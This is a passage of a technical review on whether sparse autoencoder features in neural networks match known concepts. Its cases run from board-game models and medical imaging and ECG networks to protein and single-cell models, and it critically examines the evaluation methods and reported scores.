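A more basic limit is that no network computed these activations or uses them, so there is no output for the features to affect. An SAE that found all 3,200 random directions would have correctly described how Korznikov and colleagues made their data. This would show that the method can recover concepts under favourable conditions, but it would be almost no evidence that its explanation of a real network is faithful.

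### Collages of known objects

An experiment can include a real network by controlling the images instead of the activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made 12 sets of 2,000 collages. Each collage shows four different objects, such as types of gem, from a list of 9 to 20. They ran the collages through four pretrained image networks and gave each discovery method as many features as there were objects on the list. For each object, they found the feature and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in a collage.

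Ordinary methods, including k-means, PCA, versions of NMF and three kinds of SAE, had average accuracies between 0.76 and 0.84. These are less impressive than they sound, because if all the objects are equally common, a feature that never fires would have an accuracy of 0.56 when the list has 9 objects and 0.80 when it has 20. Each object would be missing from that share of the collages.

Archetypal SAEs, the paper's own method, scored between 0.94 and 0.96. They require each feature to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to such an average in the relaxed version, which keeps features out of parts of the space that the data never occupy. They also learn more consistent features across runs. On the image network DINOv2, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the relaxed version and 0.54 with TopK.

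Archetypal SAEs found most of the gems in the collages using the same activations as the other methods, so the other methods' failures can't be mainly due to the networks not distinguishing the gems. The test is still easier than a clinical one, because every object is common and the analyst knows how many there are.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also compared dictionaries with directions that a network certainly uses, namely the weights that a classifier's last layer applies to the activation to compute each class's output. For each class, they found the feature most closely aligned with that class's weights. In ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the average alignment for TopK was about 0.17 whether the dictionary had 512 features or 32,000. The best archetypal SAE reached 0.56. Unlike the artificial datasets, this test is based on an actual computation, but a low score isn't necessarily a fault.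 The weights for "rabbit" may combine evidence from ears, paws and fur, and a dictionary that separated these would have no single feature pointing in the "rabbit" direction.

### Board games

Games let researchers study a network trained on its own task while knowing the true concepts exactly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers can work out every board position from the moves.

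Karvonen and colleagues used this model and a similar one trained on 16 million human chess games. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared the features with 768 chess properties (12 types of piece on 64 squares) and 128 Othello properties. Even the best SAEs were far from complete for both games. For Othello, the best coverage (the average best F1) was 0.52, compared with 0.27 for an untrained network and 0.99 for linear probes, so it was about a third of the way from the untrained network to the probes. A 2024 report cited in *From States to Dynamics* found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. This count isn't directly comparable with the average F1, because partial matches raise the average.

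Othello may be an unusually hard case for SAEs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that many more features are active at once in an Othello model than in ordinary language models. In some late parts of the network, the average number of active features was close to 128, the width of the layer. This makes sense for a game with dozens of discs on the board at once, but SAEs assume that only a few concepts are present in each input.

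The chess and Othello features tended to describe the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a feature would follow "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues avoided a mismatch with labels based on color by using only positions just before White's move. If they had included Black's turns, a perfect detector of the current player's knights would have looked like a poor detector of white knights. A similar mismatch could make a medical feature look worse than it is, for example if a network distinguishes the side of the chest nearer the heart while the labels use "left" and "right".

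Later work has examined the rules of the game instead of the board state. *From States to Dynamics* tested whether illegal moves can be detected from Othello-GPT's activations without labels. The detector measures the distance between activations from one move to the next and looks for a change around the suspect move. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 with the best of eight kinds of SAE. The improvement is modest and doesn't show that any single feature represents "illegal move", because the detector uses the distance across all the features together.

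*From States to Dynamics* concludes that a network can predict legal moves and contain a nearly perfect record of the board while probably relying on memorised patterns in the move lists. It describes earlier research in which an Othello model trained on real championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, and researchers have changed its predicted moves by editing its internal board. Karvonen and colleagues' chess model, however, learned from human games, so a feature that perfectly matches "knight on f3" might still have little to do with how it chooses a move.

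## Agreement with clinical concepts in images and heart recordings

Studies of medical networks usually take their concepts from clinicians' reporting standards, outlines and written reports, because medicine has no equivalent of the rules of chess, which settle whether a knight is on f3. Comparing a feature with existing labels can reveal a poor match, whereas naming it after the images on which it is strongest nearly always succeeds, because anyone can think of a name for ten similar images.

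### Names from clinicians

The naming approach is older than SAEs. *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that classify cancer in mammograms, using individual units of the last convolutional layer as features, with no dictionary. Many units responded strongly to types of diseased tissue in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for mammogram reports. After experts named the units, the method used those names to explain classifications of new mammograms, and its explanations correlated with radiologists' reports.

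*Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) lists some experts' descriptions of units next to the closest BI-RADS category. "Masses with spiculated edge" fits well under the margin of a mass. Other descriptions fit more loosely. The paper puts a unit for "advanced cancers" under "Mass", and one for dense areas with large calcifications under "Breast Composition", although calcification has its own category. A unit that responds to the chest muscle has no category. How much the units overlap with BI-RADS therefore depends partly on how loosely someone assigns the categories.

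*CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) clusters the activations of a network that predicts whether a head and neck cancer is associated with human papillomavirus (HPV). A tissue slide is too large to process whole, so the network processes small tiles and gives each one an attention weight, which sets how much the tile counts towards the prediction. Qin and colleagues ran k-means with 10 clusters on the activations of tiles from 106 slides. In one version, tiles with higher attention weights had more influence on the clusters.

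Clinicians reviewed representative tiles and confirmed names for five clusters: inflammatory cells, two kinds of connective tissue, and two kinds of tumour. One tumour type is basaloid, which is typical of HPV-positive cancers, and the other is keratinizing, which is typical of HPV-negative ones. The paper shows these five because they looked consistent and had a clear identity. It describes all ten clusters as interpretable but does not name the other five. It doesn't mention blinding or measure how well the reviewers agreed.

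The names have some support beyond the reviewers' impressions. The basaloid cluster takes up more of the HPV-positive slides and the keratinizing cluster more of the HPV-negative ones, as pathologists would expect. But the network learned from HPV labels, and the difference was clear only when its attention weights determined how much each tile counted, and modest when all tiles counted equally.

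The clusters may also come more from general tissue appearance than from the HPV network. Qin and colleagues clustered the output of UNI, the general pathology encoder that supplies the network's input, and used the share of each slide in each cluster to predict HPV status. This gave an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 and 0.89 for the two versions based on the HPV network's activations. The UNI clusters mixed tissue from the HPV-positive and HPV-negative groups more, but most of the ability to tell the groups apart was already present in UNI's output.

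### Names from a language model

Having clinicians label every feature of an SAE would be expensive, because there can be tens of thousands. *AN X-RAY IS WORTH 15 FEATURES* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used a language model instead. It trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the activations of Rad-DINO, a network for chest X-rays, using about 240,000 images. The language model described each feature based on the radiologists' reports for the X-rays that activated it most. The published examples include features for pleural effusion on one side, a pacemaker and a curved spine.

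These names describe what the reports have in common, which may not be what the feature responds to. If a feature responds to chest drains, most of the reports are likely to mention an effusion too, and the language model could reasonably name the feature after the effusion. The study does not compare individual features with labels.

Abdulaal and colleagues instead tested the names together, by having a language model combine the names of the active features for a new X-ray into a report. Across 14 standard findings, these reports had an average F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.26 for copying the report of the most similar training image and 0.42 for MAIRA-2, a model trained to write such reports. A radiologist also reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports by three systems, and the SAE-based reports needed 7% fewer edits than the others. The names must therefore contain useful information. But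 the radiologist judged sentences rather than individual features, and a wrong name could go unnoticed if other active features made up for it.

Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, explained a classifier for five chest findings, including effusion. They trained 100 transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict one set of activations from another. These produced 1.5 million candidate features, of which the researchers kept about 5,000, or 0.3%, including 600 in a "pleural" category. They chose features partly for their relevance to the diagnoses, so it is unsurprising that most of those they kept look clinical. The transcoders' input also included the text of each X-ray's report, so a "pleural" feature could respond to the word "effusion" instead of the fluid. When the paper appeared, the researchers planned to name the features with a language model and check them with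 radiologists, but had not yet done so.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used a language model, MedGemma, both to name features and to judge the names. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on activations from two networks, the medical-imaging model BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. MedGemma described the images that activated a feature. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same images and ranked five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It ranked the right one first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

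Several design choices made the test easier. Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 features, out of a dictionary of 8,192, whose top images were most alike in the organs they showed. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so the judge could pick "chest CT" over "knee MRI" even if the feature responded to something much more specific than a chest CT. The judge also saw the same images used to write the description, so the test could not detect descriptions that fail on new images. No clinician took part, and the scans show only normal anatomy, so the study cannot establish whether features match diseases.

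Its best-known result is that 10 features recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance, and 82.4% of DINOv3's, on tasks such as recognising which organs a slice shows. These percentages seem to be ratios of AUCs, which inflates them because guessing has an AUC of 0.5. BiomedParse's full activations scored 0.907, so guessing would "recover" 55% of that. With 10 features, the AUC would be about 0.80, which is 73% of the way from guessing to the full score. The same calculation gives 61% for DINOv3. Even these lower figures are impressive for 10 numbers in place of more than a thousand, but they measure how much information the features hold as a group, not whether any one of them matches an organ.

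### A language model as judge against written reports

Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, compared the names they gave to features with what radiologists had written. They trained SAEs on the activations of Merlin, a network that handles abdominal CT scans and text. They took candidate names from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms, and used ChatGPT to add synonyms. Merlin can turn a medical term into a vector comparable to a feature's direction, so each feature was named after the term with the highest cosine similarity. The method sets no minimum similarity, so every feature gets a medical name.

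MedGemma then read each patient's report and marked the names of the 25 most active features as aligned, unaligned or uncertain. On the Merlin Plus dataset, about 30–35% of the names in a typical scan were aligned. On AbdomenAtlas 3.0, fewer than 10% were aligned and more than 80% were unaligned.

These scores are hard to interpret. Radiologists often leave out normal and minor findings, so a correct name can count as unaligned because the report omits it. Similarly, Abdulaal and colleagues' method correctly mentioned a dialysis catheter that the radiologist's report had omitted. Haque and colleagues suggest that differences in the reports account for much of the gap between the datasets. Some names would also match the report by chance, since many abdominal reports mention the liver. Haque and colleagues give no score for randomly chosen terms, so it is unclear how much of the 30–35% reflects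 the features. The low scores are still more informative than selected good examples, because they show how often a plausible-sounding name has no support in the patient's record.

### Heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads, each from a different angle. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 features at each of the six layers of an ECG network. They used 150,000 recordings, cut into single-lead pieces a tenth of a second long. A feature's score for a recording is its highest value on any piece, because many abnormalities last only a moment.

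For each of 16 findings, the researchers looked for the single SAE feature with the highest AUROC on about 15,000 recordings from other patients. The average rose from 0.73 in layer 1 to 0.88 in layer 6. The best of the network's 768 raw numbers averaged 0.74 in layer 1, about the same as the SAE, and 0.78 in layer 6, so the SAE's advantage appears only deeper in the network. The SAE also had more than ten times as many candidates, but luck explains little of its success, because features made of random noise stayed close to 0.5.

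The averaged scores differ widely between findings. The table shows some of the scores for layer 6, next to those of linear probes that used all the features.

| Finding | Best single feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia (slow heartbeat) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Left bundle branch block (delayed signal to the left side) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular rhythm) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
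| Premature ventricular beats | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Old or recent heart attack, inferior wall | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Low voltage | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Coverage depends on the AUROC cut-off, as it does elsewhere. Of the 16 findings, 4 have a feature that scores at least 0.95, 9 have one that scores at least 0.9, and 14 have one that scores at least 0.8. Several findings on the paper's list, including ST elevation and premature atrial beats, are missing from its table of scores.

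A preprocessing step outside the SAE is the likely cause of the two worst results. Before a recording enters the network, this step rescales each lead to the same average and spread, which removes the absolute height of the waves. Doctors recognise low voltage by unusually small waves and often recognise hypertrophy by unusually large ones. The probes still reached 0.87 and 0.88, so the network can infer these findings from other signs. Those signs are apparently spread over many features, and no single feature combines them.

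The labels behind the strong results also came from ECG software rather than from cardiologists. Duan and colleagues searched for keywords in the software's automatic readings. A feature that matches these labels therefore agrees with a computer program, which is hardly a problem for a slow heartbeat but could be one for a heart attack. They repeated the test on PTB-XL, a dataset with labels from cardiologists, without retraining the SAE. The best features averaged 0.83 there, and the best raw numbers 0.72, so the SAE still did better on data from a different hospital and country, with different labels. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the PTB-XL labels are broad classes such as "conduction disorder".

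Labels also influenced the dictionary, although the SAE never trained on them. The researchers used labels to include extra recordings of rare findings, and chose the SAE's size and sparsity partly by counting features specific to one finding. The dictionary had 459 such features, about 6% of the total, and another 1,710 that were never active.

Most of the rest are not diagnoses. A language model described 1,000 features by the part of the heartbeat where they were active, for example a small notch just before the main spike in one lead. To test each description, the model used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new pieces of ECG. The predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the real values. This is a better test than Wesp and colleagues' because it includes pieces on which the feature is weak. But the 1,000 came from 2,991 features that passed a filter,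 which removed, among others, features without a clear position in any lead. The 63% of the dictionary that the filter removed has no tested descriptions.

Duan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the network's activations, then switched off the single feature that contributed most to each one. The matching predictions fell, for instance for left bundle branch block, but choosing the top feature made a large drop almost guaranteed. The drop shows that a new classifier can rely on the feature, but not that the ECG network does.

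### Cell types and gland shapes on tissue slides

In pathology, gene measurements provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. Cells of different types use different genes, and a technique called Xenium records where the products of selected genes lie on a slice of tissue. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with these gene maps. They used 52 cell identities, each defined by marker genes from published studies. Plasma cells, for example, are defined by their use of MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1.

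The benchmark covers 27 tissue sections from 13 organs and 11 image networks, 8 trained on pathology slides and 3 on ordinary images. Each network gets its own SAE, whose features the researchers cluster into 3,000 groups so that every network has the same number of chances to match. For each cell identity, they look for the group with the highest quality:

Q = ρ − 3U

Here ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the identity's gene map, and U measures how much the group also follows other identities. Some overlap is expected, because cell types occur together. If plasma cells and T cells have a correlation of 0.5, a group with a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells should have a correlation of about 0.3 with T cells. If the actual figure is 0.4, the excess is 0.1, and U combines these excesses across all the other identities into a penalty. Without this penalty, the 52 identities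 matched only 34 to 43 separate groups, since one group for "immune cells" could match several of them. With it, they matched 46 to 51.

Averaged over tissue types, the pathology networks scored between 0.30 and 0.37 and the others between 0.21 and 0.23. The difference was largest for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, where the correlation averaged 0.57 for pathology networks and 0.09 for the others. According to Vilars and colleagues, Le and colleagues (2024) had earlier linked SAE features of a pathology network to cell counts and found no such link in a network for natural images.

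For some identities, though, training on pathology made almost no difference. Fat cells, T cells and ovarian cancer cells had matching groups both in networks trained on pathology and in those trained on photographs, so these matches are weak evidence about what a pathology network has learned. No network had a group that followed mast cells, a type of natural killer cell or two other immune identities, and the pathology networks' average correlations for these were only 0.02 to 0.04. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect the activation of a whole patch of tissue.

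Supervised probes did much better than the matched groups. On the 27 identities suitable for both tests, the average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.54 for probes and between 0.21 and 0.37 for groups. For T cells and B cells, the probes showed a clear advantage for pathology networks but the groups did not, so the networks had learned more about these cells than the SAEs isolated.

The gene maps are also incomplete, because the available gene panels lack the main markers of fibroblasts and liver cells, two of the most common cell types in the body. The benchmark therefore leaves out both, along with identities that were too rare in the tissue to measure. Vilars and colleagues pick each best group and score it on the same patches, which inflates the scores somewhat but should affect all the networks about equally.

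*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) took its concepts from pathologists. Gleason grading rates prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from pattern 3, with well-formed glands, to pattern 5, where the glands have mostly disappeared. The researchers first trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 4,048 biopsy slides without labels, then continued training on 812 small tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined nine gland shapes. In this stage, the SAE learned to predict what share of the pathologists had marked each spot, while a penalty limited the number of features it could use for each shape. It ended with 69 named features for six shapes.

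The names fit well, but the pathologists' outlines changed the features themselves, so this is not recovery without labels. The study is more useful for indicating how well features can match expert concepts when labels help. The table gives the AUROC for each shape, using the sum of its features, on samples from pathologists whose outlines were not used in training.

| Gland shape | AUROC | Features most specific to that shape |
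|---|---|---|
| Cords | 0.95 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups | 0.94 | 3 of 12 |
| Well-formed glands | 0.92 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform (sieve-like) glands | 0.90 | 20 of 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 0.76 | 10 of 17 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside glands) | 0.72 | 1 of 5 |

Solid groups show why a high AUROC is not enough. They share most of their features with cords, which often occur in the same place, and only 3 of their 12 features are more specific to solid groups than to another shape. This is feature composition, and it happened even with labels. For comedonecrosis, the AUROC varied between 0.72 and 0.86 over seven training runs, while the AUROCs for the other five hardly changed.

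The network that assigns the grade takes the SAE's features as input, so Zafeiriou and colleagues could also test whether it uses them. Removing the named features for pattern 3 eliminated 98% of the areas that the network had assigned to that pattern. The figure was 90% for pattern 5 but only 49% for pattern 4, so much of the evidence for pattern 4 must lie in unnamed features. Removing the same number of equally active unnamed features, chosen at random, never changed the areas by more than about 31%. This is much stronger evidence that a network uses its features than the ECG experiment provides, because the predictions come from the network under study.

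### Which concepts come back

Features best match concepts that have a distinctive appearance in one place, such as the wide spike of a bundle branch block, a cord of tumour cells, or an island of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. The match is weaker for scattered cells and for categories that cover several different appearances. For example, "poorly formed and fused glands" combines two kinds of gland, and a heart attack can change an ECG in many ways depending on the attack's age and size.

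Frequency seems to matter less here than in the artificial data, where SAEs missed nearly all rare concepts. In the ECG training set, left bundle branch block appears in 4% of recordings and low voltage in 15%, yet the feature for left bundle branch block is far better. One reason may be that a bundle branch block alters every heartbeat, so it is common among the short pieces of recording that the SAE receives. Oversampling rare findings also helped. None of these studies tests truly rare diseases, so SAEs may still miss them.

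The studies also differ in what they count as a failure.

| Study | What decided the match | Left without a match |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Clinicians looking at typical tiles | 5 of 10 clusters have no name |
| Wesp and colleagues | A language model looking at the top images | All but 100 of 8,192 features went untested |
| Haque and colleagues | A language model reading reports | 65–70% of the top names in a typical scan on one dataset, over 90% on the other |
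| Duan and colleagues | Automatic ECG readings | 2 of 16 findings, at a cut-off of 0.8 |
| Vilars and colleagues | Gene maps | At least 4 of 52 cell identities |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Outlines by three pathologists | 3 of 9 gland shapes, and 1,979 of 2,048 features |

Labels that existed before the features have the advantage of being blind, since the pathologists who outlined the glands could not have known which features an SAE would later learn. A clinician who looks at a cluster's most typical tiles, however, knows that the researchers hope for a name. A simple remedy would be to mix in random sets of tiles and see whether the clinician names those too.

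Features without a match may still be meaningful. Some follow normal anatomy, like the unit for the chest muscle, and others follow how a laboratory made the image. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) found features that follow the scanner used for prostate samples. Clinical vocabularies are meant to describe patients, so they have no term for most of these features.

### When the experts disagree

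If experts disagree about a concept, even a perfect feature will get an imperfect score. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 X-rays show an effusion, and a radiologist finds 180 of them but wrongly marks 20 others. A feature that fires on exactly the 200 real effusions matches 180 of the radiologist's 200 positive labels, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9.

A feature can score higher than two experts' agreement with each other, although researchers often treat that agreement as the highest score anyone could expect. If a second radiologist makes as many mistakes as the first, but independently, the two will both mark only about 162 of the same real effusions. Their F1 with each other is then 0.81, below the perfect feature's 0.9. If they make the same mistakes, for example by overlooking small effusions, their agreement will be high and the perfect feature will look worse than either of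 them.

Zafeiriou and colleagues compared their prostate grading network with three pathologists on a separate set of biopsies, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The pathologists' kappas with each other ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and the network's kappas with them from 0.75 to 0.80, so a better grading method might not score noticeably higher on these slides. Changing the scanner made more difference, and on one of the other two machines the network's kappas fell to between 0.63 and 0.73.

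A feature's score can also depend on which expert it is compared with. In another dataset, Zafeiriou and colleagues compared the combined features for pattern 5 with each of six pathologists' outlines. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, although not every pathologist had graded every sample. A study with only one of these pathologists would not have shown this variation.

Disagreement among experts can remove a concept from the count. Zafeiriou and colleagues dropped three of the nine gland shapes that the pathologists outlined because too few spots had marks from at least two of the three pathologists. Some of these shapes are rare, but a shape that pathologists often saw but seldom agreed on would also have been dropped. Four of the six remaining shapes have an AUROC of about 0.9 or more, so coverage is 67%, or 44% if all nine shapes are counted.

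## Agreement with expert knowledge of proteins, cells and chess

Many medical networks learn from diagnoses or written reports, so a feature that matches a clinical concept may partly recover concepts that people supplied in the training data. Models of proteins, cells and board games allow a cleaner test because many of them never see an expert category during training. Researchers can also compare these models' features with the large public databases that biologists maintain, or with the exact rules and centuries of theory in chess, much of which programmers have written into chess engines.

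A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2, the protein model in most of these studies, was trained only on such strings, about 65 million of them according to *GeoEPred*. Training hides about 15% of the letters, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. The training data has no labels showing that one stretch of a chain binds a metal or that another cuts DNA. Swiss-Prot, a database that curators annotate by hand, records such functions.

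The labels are not completely independent of the training data, though. Related proteins have similar sequences, and curators often rely on that similarity to label a domain (a section of the chain with its own structure or function), so a model that had only memorised which sequences resemble each other could match many of these labels. *InterPLM* cites evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns preserved by evolution instead of learning the physics of proteins.

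### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

*InterPLM* used the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and represents each amino acid with an activation of 320 numbers. The researchers trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers and compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, including active sites, binding sites and many kinds of domain. They sampled 50,000 proteins, used half to match features with concepts, and tested the matches on the other half. For each feature-concept pair, they tried five thresholds for counting the feature as active and kept the one with the highest F1.

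They modified the usual F1 by calculating precision per amino acid but recall per domain, because features tend to be much narrower than the labels. For example, one feature fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so its ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. If a domain counts as found whenever the feature fires anywhere inside it, recall and F1 both rise to 1.

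This rule makes high recall easy. A feature that fired at random on 1 in 50 amino acids would hit almost every domain of 300 amino acids, but its precision would be low unless the domain made up much of the test data. A match therefore means that the feature fires somewhere in most examples of the domain and rarely elsewhere, though it may not mark where the domain begins and ends.

Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, with an F1 above 0.5 on both halves of the data. They covered up to 143 concepts, a third of the list. The 320 individual neurons did much worse, with at most 46 matching a concept and at most 15 concepts covered.

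Part of that difference comes from the size of the dictionary. The 2,548 matching features are 25% of all features, and the 46 matching neurons are 14% of all neurons, so a feature was less than twice as likely as a neuron to match a concept. The larger gain in the number of concepts matched could come from having 32 times as many features as neurons.

A control with randomised weights makes that explanation unlikely. The researchers shuffled the values within each set of ESM-2's weights, ran the same proteins through the scrambled network, trained new SAEs on its activations and repeated the search. These SAEs had as many features as before, but none of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds did match a single type of amino acid.

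The difference makes sense. ESM-2 starts with a separate list of numbers for each type of amino acid, so even a scrambled network gives different amino acids different activations. But recognising a kinase domain requires information from many positions, which a scrambled network combines haphazardly. A feature for glycine is therefore almost no evidence about what ESM-2 has learned, even with an F1 of 0.995, while a feature for a kinase domain is some evidence. The control doesn't show that the match depends on anything specific to ESM-2, however, since any method that learned which sequences are related might produce similar features.

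The test data in *InterPLM* are also not fully separate, because the paper split its proteins at random and close relatives could end up in both halves. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) reduced this problem by grouping proteins that were at least 30% identical and taking at most one from each group.

Several features often match the same label. *InterPLM* describes three that match the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients. Their F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to these receptors, and the other two respond to barrels of many kinds. All three count as matches at a cut-off of 0.5, although "beta barrel" would be a better name for the last two.

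Setlur and colleagues found the opposite case in the same model, where four features shared the label of a single domain but fired on different parts of it. The label was correct for each feature but omitted most of what distinguished it from the others. In layer 4, they could distinguish features with the same label by the protein's local shape in 78% of the 578 label groups they examined.

Laboratory measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on database labels alone. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched features to functional labels and then examined mutations whose effects biologists had measured. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a matched feature, the more function the protein had lost. The SAE had not learned from these measurements, so the matched features track protein function as well as curators' labels.

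### Larger models match more concepts

If matches came only from patterns in the sequences, they shouldn't depend much on the network examined. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) compared the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2 with the 3-billion-parameter version, whose activations another network, ESMFold, uses to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure.

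The evaluation used *InterPLM*'s version of F1 and a list of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. Every dictionary had 20,480 features, with 100 active at a time. The table shows the share of concepts for which at least one feature had an F1 above 0.5. The ranges cover TopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

| Concepts | 3 billion parameters | 8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Domains (256) | 75–76% | 20–28% |
| Regions (55) | 35–36% | 18–24% |
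| Zinc fingers (15) | 33% | 13% |
| Short motifs (37) | 14–16% | 5–8% |
| Targeting peptides (5) | 100% | 80% |
| All 476, including types not shown | 48.9% | 15–20% |

The TopK and Matryoshka SAEs each covered 233 concepts on the larger model, compared with 95 and 72 on the smaller one. The larger model also had the better feature for about 400 of the concepts, with an F1 score higher by 0.25 on average, so the result doesn't depend on the cut-off. According to an abstract of *InterPLM* on PREreview, a preprint review site, a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 also yielded substantially more concepts than the smallest ESM-2.

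This is good evidence that the matches depend on the network's activations. The protein sequences and labels were the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from what the larger model learned, because the larger model also has more numbers per amino acid, 2,560 instead of 320. A limit of 100 active features is tight for 2,560 numbers but loose for 320, which may have left the smaller model's features less distinct.

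The results for the smallest model suggest that the SAE matters. *InterPLM* matched up to a third of its concepts in that model, compared with 15–20% for Parsan and colleagues. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the concept lists and training procedures differed and *InterPLM* used labels to choose the best of 20 SAEs for each layer. Parsan and colleagues didn't repeat the concept search on randomised networks of both sizes, which would have shown how much coverage rises with width alone.

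Comparing the same network before and after further training avoids the problem of width. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function. The researchers trained SAEs on the model's internal representation of a folded protein before and after teaching it Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. They also trained an SAE on the model's input, which comes from another protein model, ESM-C. Coverage here means the number of concepts with a dedicated feature.

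| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domains, repeats and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| *RumiFold*, before function training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| *RumiFold*, after function training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

Coverage rose in all three categories after function training, most clearly for domains and motifs. The matches therefore depend on what the model has learned. However, this training used expert labels, so the extra matches are less surprising than those in ESM-2. In an untrained dictionary of the same size, 1.1% of features had labels.

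The ESM-C input has the highest share of labelled features but the lowest coverage, presumably because many of its features match the same few concepts. A paper that reported only the first column would make it seem that *RumiFold* had lost biological concepts, when it had gained them.

Genome models show similar matches. Some SAE features in Evo 2, which learned from unlabelled DNA, follow protein-coding regions, the boundaries between exons and introns, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. These are selected examples, so they don't show the dictionary's coverage.

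### Cell models: known groups of genes, little regulation

A feature can match a biological category even if the model has learned nothing about how the category works. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested for both such matches and knowledge of how the categories work in Geneformer and scGPT, which were trained on the gene activity of about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of activity, while scGPT receives their activity levels. Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models, which produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

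To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was strongest and checked whether they overlapped with a known group of genes more than expected by chance. The groups came from five databases of biological processes, pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. After correction for multiple tests, 45–59% of the features in each Geneformer layer and 29–34% in each scGPT layer had at least one label. Typical labels were cell division, DNA repair and the organisation of mitochondria.

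This standard is much easier to meet than an F1 of 0.5. Suppose a pathway contains 100 of 5,000 genes, and 6 of a feature's top 20 genes belong to it. An overlap that large would occur by chance about once in 600,000 tries, so the feature would probably get the label. Yet the list of 20 genes has an F1 of only 0.1 as a detector of the pathway, because it includes 14 genes from outside the pathway and misses 94 of the pathway's 100.

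The second test concerned regulation. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a database called TRRUST lists many of their known targets. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that had suppressed individual genes in a line of leukaemia cells, and chose 100 of those genes, including 48 that code for transcription factors in TRRUST. The test had three steps:

1. Run 20 cells with the suppressed gene through Geneformer and find the features that respond differently than in untreated cells.
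2. Collect the genes on which those features are strongest.
3. Check whether they include more of the transcription factor's known targets than chance would predict.

Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the responding features pointed to the right targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%. If the check had a false-positive rate of 5%, two or three would pass by chance.

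The original SAE had been trained on a single type of cell, so Kendiukhov tested whether that was the problem. A new SAE, also trained on immune, kidney and lung cells, succeeded for 5 of the 48. None of these five was among the original three, so the increase looks more like chance than progress. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself.

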